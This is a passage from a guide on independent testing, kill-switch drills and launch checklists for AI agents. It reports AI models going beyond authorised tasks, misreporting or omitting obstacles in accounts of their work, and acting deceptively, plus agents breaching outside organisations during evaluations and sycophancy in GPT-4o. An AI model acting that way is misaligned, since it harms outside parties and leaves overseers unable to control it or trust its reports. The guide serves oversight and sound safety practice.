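Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, guidance from Malaysia's government digital agency, requires all three kinds of independence at every stage of development. That would be excessive for a small agent, but choosing the tester early helps. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes organisations that discover late in a project that their assessors belong to the team doing the work. Replacing them at that point causes delay.

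Operators may see any outside test as a delay, and the National Academies warn that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut independent checking when they should increase it. If the example agent's tester needed a week, 1,000 tasks would have to wait or go to people. That usually does little harm when the tasks are software fixes. When a late launch could itself hurt people, the operator should book the tester while the builder is still working, so that most of the tester's preparation is done before the agent is ready.

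### How much independence an agent needs

IEC 61508 asks for more independence as the possible harm increases. The 1997 draft distinguishes an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, which has separate management and resources. It recommends the following minimum for most stages of a safety system's life:

| Possible result of a failure | Minimum assessor |
|---|---|
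| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or department |
| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the stricter one is preferred if the design is new or complex, or if there is a lack of experience with similar designs. Anyone who chooses less independence than the recommended minimum should record why. The draft uses the same pattern for the design of the system itself, with four safety grades. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the 2010 edition keeps this pattern.

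Intertek says the added independence is meant to guard against people's tendency to confirm their own work and against technical mistakes. Intertek and Yokogawa both sell assessments, so they benefit from strict requirements. The pattern comes from the standard, but it reflects expert judgement, and the companies cite no experiment showing that each added level prevents more accidents.

Such an assessment can be fairly modest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare and another day or two for the visit and interviews. They check only the most important documents. Lundteigen also notes that the current edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety systems. The standard can therefore serve only as a model for agents, and an operator can't claim to comply with it by borrowing this scale of assessment.

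A similar scale for agents could look like this:

| Agent | Who should test it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A solo operator's agent that answers questions on one forum, with no payment card or private data | An acquaintance runs the drill from written notes | The acquaintance may miss technical faults or be too polite to report a failure |
| An agent that writes to strangers, changes code or spends small amounts | A competent person from outside the project, who reports to someone other than the builder | The tester and the builder may share an employer |
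| An agent that handles many customers' money or private data | A separate department with its own manager and budget | The whole company may want an early launch |
| A large deployment that could seriously harm many people | An outside body that the operator cannot dismiss over a bad result, with others rechecking a sample of its work | The body may still depend on the industry for income and staff |

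A solo operator can have an acquaintance test the notes in an evening. The operator starts the agent on simulated work, gives the acquaintance the notes and a laptop, and stays silent. If the acquaintance has to ask for a password, the notes are incomplete. The operator still tests the agent's behaviour alone, against a pass mark written down beforehand, and should not describe the result as an independent assessment.

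The example agent belongs in the second row because it writes to strangers and has a card with a weekly cap of $200. But for its first launch, the operator should use the third row, because the agent is new and the operator has no experience with similar ones. A small organisation has no separate testing department, and Omron notes that some companies need an outside organisation to provide even one independent person. The agent's operator could hire an outside tester for a few days, then use a suitable colleague for later launches if the first ones go well.

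Different people can test different items. Almost anyone can confirm that the bank declines a payment above the limit, but checking credentials takes technical skill. The operator can save the specialist's time for items that could block the launch and are hard to judge.

### The builder's share

Builders may become less careful if they know someone else will check their work. In the earlier example, where a builder forgot each of 20 conditions 2% of the time, a tester who caught nine in ten omissions cut the chance that any remained from 33% to about 4%. If the builder relaxed and forgot each condition 10% of the time, that chance would rise to 18%. It would return to 33%, the original figure without a tester, only if the builder forgot each condition 20% of the time, ten times as often as before.

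Having a separate tester helps only if the tester stays careful. If the tester trusts the builder and catches only half of the omissions, the benefit disappears when the builder forgets just 4% of the conditions. Both might become less careful without noticing because each relies on the other.

In the Gujarat experiment, plants reduced their pollution when they faced more accurate audits, which is some evidence that outside checks can make people more careful. But the plants risked penalties, and a builder who faces no consequences for submitting careless work may not react the same way.

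The builder should test the agent first and submit it to the independent tester only when it appears ready. The operator can record how many faults the tester finds that the builder's tests should have caught. If that number rises from one launch to the next, the builder is probably relying too much on the tester.

The builder also supplies the evidence. For the example agent, this includes a list of its credentials and permissions, the shutdown instructions, and the records of all test runs, even failed ones. The builder should also disclose any known weaknesses. Without this material, an outside tester would spend most of the available time rediscovering how the agent works.

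The tester repeats a random sample of the builder's runs and adds new cases. The builder can answer questions and correct misunderstandings in writing, but should not help with the drill or edit the tester's findings. The builder repairs any faults the tester finds. If the tester writes a repair, someone else should test that part, because the tester has become its builder.

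## Who tests AI systems now, and on what terms

Most outside tests of AI systems are done with the consent of the company that made the system, which usually decides what the testers may see. Outside testers have published many findings about AI models, but none appears to have published a test of a company's whole shutdown procedure. The operator of a public agent can hire someone to test the agent's behaviour, but may have no published example to follow for the kill switch drill.

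### Six kinds of tester

Terms differ from one contract to the next, but these are typical:

| Tester | Who chooses and pays | Access | Can it publish? | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | The company | Usually the widest, including code and logs | Only if the company agrees | Yes, if managers have given it that power |
| Hired security firm | The company or the operator | Whatever the contract lists | Usually only if the client agrees | Only if the client has promised to wait for a pass |
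| Non-profit evaluator | The company invites it; donors pay most of its costs | Negotiated each time | Often, after the company has removed confidential details | No |
| Government institute | The government pays; the company usually volunteers | Negotiated, sometimes before release | Often in part | Generally no |
| Accredited auditor | Usually the company | Whatever the standard and the contract require | Usually a short statement of the result | Only if a law or contract requires a pass |
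| Certifier of agents | The company that wants the certificate | Documents, and sometimes the agent itself | The certificate, seldom the full results | Only if customers insist on a certificate |

Of the groups that test AI systems, only internal teams often have the power to delay a release. OpenAI now requires a test of whether a new model behaves as intended before more employees can use it, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), an article by Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Such a rule is effective only if the team can fail a model that its managers want to release.

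A hired security firm is the most realistic choice for the example agent. Such firms know how to find stray credentials and excessive permissions, though some have little experience judging what a language model writes to strangers. The client usually decides who sees the results, as with PacketLabs' unpublished test of HubSpot's Breeze. The operator could use the contract to let maintainers read a summary even if the agent fails.

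Non-profit evaluators mostly study the largest companies' models. The early work of one such evaluator, METR, on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots rather than audits, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to disclose what it found. It now publishes more, but it still needs a company's invitation.

Testers also have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days instead of weeks before a release, and that several often share one connection to the model with a usage limit. If five testers share a connection that allows 100 test runs a day, each gets 20 and needs 15 days to complete the 299 clean runs that would show a failure rate below 1%. A tester with three days could complete 60 runs, which, if all were clean, would show only that the failure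 rate is below about 5%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, test AI systems without depending on fees from the companies involved. Most of this testing is voluntary, so they need the companies' cooperation. Both concentrate on the most capable models, so neither is likely to test a small agent.

AI evaluators currently audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California is still writing its requirements for AI auditors. Financial auditors, by contrast, have worked for generations under accreditation rules, which require an auditor to show a recognised body that it is competent and independent.

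Certificates differ in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could be certified under it and still have an agent that restarts after a shutdown. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, promotes AIUC-1, a standard for agents themselves, and offers insurance. An insurer has a reason to look for faults because it pays for failures, but a business that sells certificates also has a reason to keep its customers happy. An operator should ask any certifier whether anyone stopped the agent in the middle of a task, and what it did next.

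Few testers could answer that question about an AI company. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, and nobody has published an independent check of OpenAI's Control Room. Some companies may have paid for private shutdown tests, but operators can't rely on unpublished results.

### METR's review of the July incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

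| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days at first, six in the end |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of their main message board |
| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model involved | No access |
| Publication | METR could describe its terms; OpenAI could remove any other information that was not public |
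| Excluded | OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |

The extra days made a large difference. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI added 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. METR substantially revised its account after each return. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the independent report would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

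Even six days was far too little time to read the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators, though it found no specific case of this.

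OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers couldn't use it. This reasonable precaution prevented the investigators from checking how the model behaved under other conditions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

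METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating what to remove. METR stands by its conclusions, but even when no fees are involved, an evaluator that needs to be invited back has some of the same reasons for leniency as the auditors in Gujarat, who needed factories to hire them again.

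#### The complaints and OpenAI's answer

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company appeared to have restricted the review. Citing the New York Times, he said OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. METR's account partly supports him, since almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, although OpenAI had set a period of 18 days. Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If they were OpenAI's agents, the review did not cover much of their activity.

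Other members of Congress had similar objections. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the investigators could not study the agents' use of message boards in May or the damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that OpenAI had removed many important details about the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). METR said that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, which is narrower than a denial.

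OpenAI had answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August by referring him to its conference presentation, its blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and reports from two other companies. Casar called this insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. OpenAI had also relied on the review to answer questions that were outside the review's agreed scope. On the day of Blumenthal's letter, however, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that would include independent assessment.

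OpenAI deserves some credit for the review. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let the investigators return and increased the amount of analysis they could run each minute. METR thought this set a strong precedent. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blames OpenAI for very restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wants a law to require it if companies won't agree.

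### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, but the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

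Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, far longer than METR had in the summer. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons and will choose the staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's access is narrower than what it proposed in October, when it said evaluators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

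Goodfire will have "deep access" to internal systems, which it will use to monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. This makes Goodfire partly a builder of these systems, so someone else should test its corrections.

Mother Jones has its own interest in criticizing these terms, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But most of the restrictions it describes come from the announcements themselves, which anyone can check. Some limits are sensible, since a company can't let every visitor copy an unreleased model. But it could protect such secrets without choosing which employees an assessor may question. None of the terms that Mother Jones describes would let an assessor stop a launch.

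The example agent's operator can easily offer better terms. The operator can show a tester all the logs, settings and failed tests, and replace live credentials with test ones. If it withholds something, the tester should name the omission in the report so that readers know which conclusions it affects.

### Tests that caused harm

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test with reduced safeguards. Testers often reduce safeguards because they can learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every dangerous request. An agent under test may therefore need stronger containment than the same agent in public use.

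Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured evaluations. An agent can do the same harm to people during a test as it can while working for a customer. In July, Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that harmful software from one of these evaluations ran on 15 systems.

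Independent testers can make these mistakes too. AISI gave agents access to the live internet in 122 cybersecurity test runs before unusual data transfers led it to stop in July. If each run independently had a 1% chance of affecting a real outside system, the chance of at least one accident in 122 runs would be 71%. At 0.1% per run, it would be about 11%.

Internet access can make a test more realistic, and some faults may appear only when an agent uses real websites. But the owners of those websites have not agreed to take part. For most tests of the example agent, a copy of its environment would be enough. If testers need a real outside service, they should get the owner's consent first.

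During an outside test, the tester is in effect the agent's operator and takes on the duty to stop it. The test therefore needs its own short checklist:

1. The environment holds only test accounts, and a deliberate attempt to reach an unapproved outside address fails.
2. The owner of every outside system in the test has agreed in writing to its use.
3. The tester has a stop control that does not depend on the builder, and has used it successfully on harmless work.
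4. An alert pauses the runs automatically, and a named person is on duty until they end.
5. Each run has a fixed limit on time, spending and the number of agents.
6. The tester knows whom to tell if an action reaches a stranger, and how quickly.
7. The credentials expire when the test ends, and someone checks the next day that nothing is still running.

The third item is blocking because the agent would keep acting while the tester phoned the builder for help. The tester and the builder should also agree that either of them may stop the test without the other's consent. If the alarm is false, they lose an afternoon's work, and the tester can repeat the interrupted runs.

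The checklist also applies to tests that builders run themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models when these incidents happened, so outside testers did not cause the problem, and bringing them in would not fix it.

### Laws, orders and promises

California has gone furthest towards regulating the testers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system to certify independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems and models for risk. The state must certify them by 1 January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

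Neither law appears to require developers to hire one of these testers. *Too many AI cooks in the kitchen?*, an early description of the bills from the California State Senate, says checks under SB 813 would be voluntary and AB 1405 would not dictate how auditors test. The bills changed before Newsom signed them, but his advisers later recommended making independent tests compulsory, which suggests that the laws don't already require them.

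On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the rules on how verification organisations can apply. It also asks for advice on placing verifiers inside large AI developers, and on requiring a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify. The order doesn't require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

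Advice delivered in November proposes compulsory safety standards, independent tests throughout a model's development and use, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. If the state publishes the results, they could be the first public evidence about a company's shutdown procedure.

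CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several proposals to protect testers' independence. The state would license testers and could revoke their licences. Officials might also assign testers to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

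Verifiers would also give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would clearly improve on the terms of METR's review, which let OpenAI remove information before publication. A company could challenge a shutdown order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. None of this is binding, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December.

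OpenAI supports Illinois's SB 315, which Lehane lists with frontier-safety laws in California and New York. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has not passed. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, and would bar developers from releasing such a system without taking part in the tests.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court.

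| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the example agent's operator |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law; certification due by 1 January 2028 | None required; the operator could later choose a certified tester |
| AB 1405 | Law; first steps due by 1 December 2027 | An auditor the operator hires may have to register |
| Newsom's order and the advice that followed | The order is in force; the advice is not binding | None |
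| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | None; it concerns developers of the most advanced models |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary; OpenAI has named four assessors | Indirect, if they find faults in the model the agent uses |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Indirect, through a model supplier that signed |

SB 315 also targets developers of advanced models, so none of these measures would require a small operator to hire an independent tester before launching an agent that writes to strangers. The maintainers of the 12 projects could have more influence. If they accepted fixes only from agents with a published drill result, the operator would have to produce one or keep its agent out of those projects.

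### Should outside tests be compulsory?

The strongest evidence for compulsory tests is that, without them, a company that invites testers can choose the dates they study, the staff they meet and the questions they leave out, or decline the test altogether. Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight exists. A legal duty to test would also protect careful companies from competitors that save time by skipping tests.

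OpenAI supports a duty for the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, but wants to exempt start-ups and small developers. Lehane argues that federal rules should not entrench the largest companies, and acknowledges that OpenAI now backs some state bills it had not endorsed before. The company has an interest in the outcome, since one national standard would be easier to follow than many state ones. But its argument about small developers is reasonable, because a four-day test at $1,000 a day would cost the example agent's operator as much as the agent's whole spending allowance for 20 weeks.

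Opponents of compulsory tests can also point to a shortage of good testers. If a law required thousands of tests next year, evaluators who are already short of time would have to rush them, or less competent firms would take the work. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, but many were false while the factories chose and paid the auditors. A law that requires a test but lets the company pick a lenient tester could produce mostly unreliable reports.

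Another criticism, from people who want stricter limits on AI, is that evaluations could make dangerous work look acceptable. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that experts can't yet agree on how to make advanced AI safe, so companies should have to prove that their research won't endanger everyone before they continue it. A reader replied that evaluators' findings have often helped to get safety regulations passed. Both could be right, since a test can alert lawmakers to a danger and still be too weak to justify a release.

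This criticism applies much less to an agent that submits software fixes, because it can do only limited harm and a drill can measure whether it stops. For such agents, lawmakers could start with something cheaper than a professional audit and require the operator to publish who tested the agent, who paid the tester, what the tester could not examine and how long the agent took to stop. A solo operator could do this in an evening with an acquaintance's help, and a maintainer could read the answers before letting the agent into a project.

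## The launch decision and the complete checklist

Before the example agent contacts its first maintainer, one person must review all the test results and decide whether it may start. The checklist below combines the limits, behaviour tests and kill switch drill into 18 items. A "colleague" works for the operator but did not build the agent, and an "outsider" is a competent tester from outside the project. An outsider also rechecks a random sample of whatever the builder tests.

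| | Condition | Evidence | Who tests it | Blocks launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written purpose covers what the agent may do, must never do and must ask about | Builder and operator sort 20 sample tasks the same way | Colleague | Yes |
| 2 | The agent has only the permissions its work needs | Services refuse forbidden actions tried with its credentials | Outsider | Yes |
| 3 | The agent has its own accounts, and its credentials expire | A copied credential fails on another computer, and the original fails the next day | Outsider | Yes |
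| 4 | The bank and mail service cap total spending and messages | A series of small payments and emails stops at each cap | Colleague | Yes |
| 5 | Irreversible actions need a person's approval | Mail log shows nothing sent before approval; editing the text cancels it | Outsider | Yes |
| 6 | The agent cannot change its backups | Deletion fails, and a restored copy opens on another machine | Colleague | No |
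| 7 | Every message and fix identifies the AI and a human contact | A newcomer recognises the AI and gets a human reply within a day | Colleague | Yes |
| 8 | Every site the agent uses allows it | Dated copy of each site's rules; the harness refuses an unlisted site | Colleague | Yes |
| 9 | A named person and a deputy can stop the agent without asking anyone | One of them answers a call at night and withdraws a credential | Colleague | Yes |
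| 10 | The agent meets a pass mark on ordinary tasks | Records of all runs, including failures | Builder | No |
| 11 | It behaves acceptably after rejections, insults and tool faults | Full records of new test cases | Outsider | Yes |
| 12 | It does not act on planted instructions | Service logs show no attempt to follow them | Outsider | Yes |
| 13 | It keeps its rules during long runs and when sub-agents report errors | The same tests after one hour and after 20 | Builder | No |
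| 14 | The agent cannot alter its logs | An attempt with its credentials fails | Colleague | Yes |
| 15 | A severe alert, or the loss of the monitor, pauses the agent and pages someone | A simulated alert; the monitor switched off | Colleague | Yes |
| 16 | The kill switch meets its pass marks | Drill results from the mail, payment and hosting services | Outsider | Yes |
| 17 | The agent pauses if its model becomes unavailable | It does not switch models when the tester cancels the supplier's key | Builder | No |
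| 18 | The launch has stages, with conditions for widening and withdrawing | A dated plan that predates the first task | Colleague | Yes |

The builder tests none of the 14 blocking items. If the testers have already attached their evidence, a meeting that spends three minutes on each item takes 54 minutes.

### A solo operator and a large company

Five checklist items don't apply to an agent that only answers questions on one forum, has no mailbox, payment card or sub-agents, and is run by the programmer who built it. The agent has no emails or payments to approve (item 5) and no data worth backing up (item 6). The harness can restart it every morning, so it never works for 20 hours (item 13). The forum keeps its own record of every post (item 14), and the agent has no second supplier to switch to (item 17).

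The programmer can test most of the remaining 13 items alone, but an acquaintance should run the drill. The signature is a harder problem because the programmer is the builder, the operator and the person in charge. A partial solution is to give the acquaintance a veto, so that the agent can't start until they have signed the drill result. This is weaker than an independent decision, since the acquaintance may not want to spoil a friend's launch.

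A company with hundreds of agents on the same harness can test some items, such as log storage, once for all of them. Each agent still needs its own drill and its own check of purpose, permissions and credentials, because one team may have added a key or a scheduled job that the others lack. The signer's pay and targets should not depend on the launch date.

At this size, the signer may approve the launch only because every department has approved its own item. The signer can choose two items at random and ask to see the evidence, which takes a few minutes and gives the departments a reason to have it ready.

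### Two published lists

The checklist by Huo and colleagues has ten items, half of them for the period after launch. These include monitoring trajectories, collecting users' reports of failures and measuring how thorough the tests were. The checklist includes a review of trajectories by domain experts but doesn't require anyone to be independent of the builder. It also includes rollback procedures but doesn't require rehearsing them, and it doesn't specify which failures should stop a launch or who decides.

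Huo and colleagues give better advice on complaints than the sample checklist does. Item 7 of the checklist requires only a contact who replies, while they recommend matching each report with the trajectory that produced it, so that someone can find the cause. They also recommend keeping trajectories at least until the rollout ends.

When a task fails, they suggest trying to correct the agent before rolling it back, for example by asking it to reflect on its mistake and try again. That makes sense if a software fix fails its tests. But if the agent has just sent a maintainer a false accusation, the operator should pause it first, because at 40 actions a minute, a second attempt could make matters worse.

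The UK's NCSC concentrates on people. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists five roles to settle before deployment: who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. None of the five is a tester, and naming someone to stop the agent doesn't prove that they can. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports the NCSC's clear rule for the launch decision: an agent isn't ready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

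### Signing and exceptions

The person in charge of the agent signs the launch decision, unless they built it. They will be called when the agent fails, so they have a good reason to read the evidence. The signature covers one version of the agent, so the record should list that version's model, instructions, tools and permissions, along with the test results and the date.

If a blocking item fails, the agent doesn't launch. The operator can fix the fault or remove whatever makes the item necessary. For instance, if the bank can't enforce a weekly cap, the example agent could launch without a payment card.

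A failed non-blocking item needs a written exception with a reason, a temporary precaution and an expiry date. Suppose the agent fails item 13 because it forgets a rule after 20 hours. The signer could allow the launch with a 14-day exception because the builder needs that long to move the rule into the harness. In the meantime, the harness would restart the agent with fresh instructions every eight hours. On the expiry date, the harness should pause the agent unless a tester has recorded a pass, because people may otherwise forget to end the exception.

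Each exception may be reasonable, but a signer who waived every item would launch the agent as if there had been no checklist. Maintainers would be worse off than with an agent labelled "untested", because they would infer from the signed record that someone had found it safe. A simple safeguard is to allow no more than two open exceptions and require a more senior person to approve any renewal.

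NASA's space shuttle programme had a similar problem. In 1985, after finding damage to the seals in a booster rocket, the manager of the booster project made the problem a formal constraint on later launches, then regularly waived it. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated found no system that required every level of management to consider such waivers, so the manager could issue them without anyone else's agreement.

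Pressure to launch often comes from a promised date. The signer can resist it more easily if the pass marks were set before the tests and they can offer a smaller launch instead of refusing. Managers may also try to reclassify a failed blocking item as non-blocking, so any change to an item's blocking status should take effect only from the next launch.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

#### GPT-4o, April 2025

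On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had generally looked good. The new version had also seemed popular in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users'. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

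Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the automated and A/B test results ahead of its human testers' warning. But that warning was vague, since some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, so no blocking test failed, and a rule against launching after such a failure wouldn't have stopped the update.

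Testers probably have vague doubts about many releases that turn out well, and blocking every such release would be impractical. An operator could instead give a tester two days to turn a doubt into a test. For GPT-4o, a few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas might have been enough to test the doubt.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in them.

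By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some users may have had the faulty version for almost five days. OpenAI then promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

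#### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting its work.

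Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. A score that averaged the two might have hidden that risk.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o, but one case can't prove that the promise caused it. The company was also under scrutiny for several security incidents. It still released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

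In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These facts don't prove that business pressure affected the decision, but a careful signer should expect such pressure.

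According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved version 6.1. The new version may still be much better than 6.1, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6. But Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell from her statement whether the new model met the same standard. A published pass mark and a list of exceptions would make that clear.

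### Releasing the agent in stages

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The example agent's operator could use this plan:

| Stage | Hours and projects | Weekly tasks | Other caps | Condition for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office hours, two projects | 50 | Two emails an hour, no payment card | 100 tasks checked, no serious failure |
| 2 | Office hours, six projects | 150 | Five emails an hour, $50 a week | 300 tasks checked, no serious failure, and a passed night drill |
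| 3 | All hours, all 12 projects | 1,000 | Ten emails an hour, $200 a week | None |

A serious failure is any action that the written purpose forbids. If one occurs, the operator pauses the agent, repairs it and starts again from stage 1. If more than five in 100 fixes are faulty, the operator moves the agent back one stage. If nobody answers an alert, the agent goes back to running only during office hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce an agent's access.

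Suppose 2% of the agent's tasks involve a serious failure that testing missed, and the operator takes a week to notice. In that week, a full launch would produce about 20 such failures, and stage 1 would produce one. If someone checks every task, the two weeks of stage 1 have an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure. At ten minutes a task, checking takes about eight hours a week in stage 1 and 25 in stage 2.

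Under this plan, the agent completes only 400 tasks in its first four weeks instead of 4,000, so people have to do the other 3,600 or leave them until later. Clean results from daytime work on six projects are also weak evidence of how the agent will perform at night or on the other six projects, so someone should keep checking a sample of its work in stage 3.

The GPT-4o case shows why an operator should be careful about which results count toward wider access. If the operator widened access whenever maintainers accepted most of the agent's fixes, an agent that wrote plausible but faulty fixes could gain access quickly. A reviewer therefore needs to check some of the accepted fixes too.

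Large companies can restrict features as well as the number of users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with other paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers. A stage lasting a few days can produce plenty of data when a model has many users, but it may miss faults that develop slowly or that people take time to report.

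An operator who withdraws an agent should also write down what has to change before the agent resumes. OpenAI says it did something similar in August 2026, when it restarted a large training run only after setting stricter safety and security requirements.

### When to run items again

A signature covers only the version that people tested. After a change, the operator reopens the items whose evidence may no longer be valid:

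| Change | Items to run again |
|---|---|
| New model | 10–13, 15–18 |
| New instructions | 1, 10–13 |
| New tool | 2–5, 11, 12, 16 |
| New permission | 2, 4, 5, 12, 16 |
| New operator | 1, 3, 7, 9, 15, 16 |

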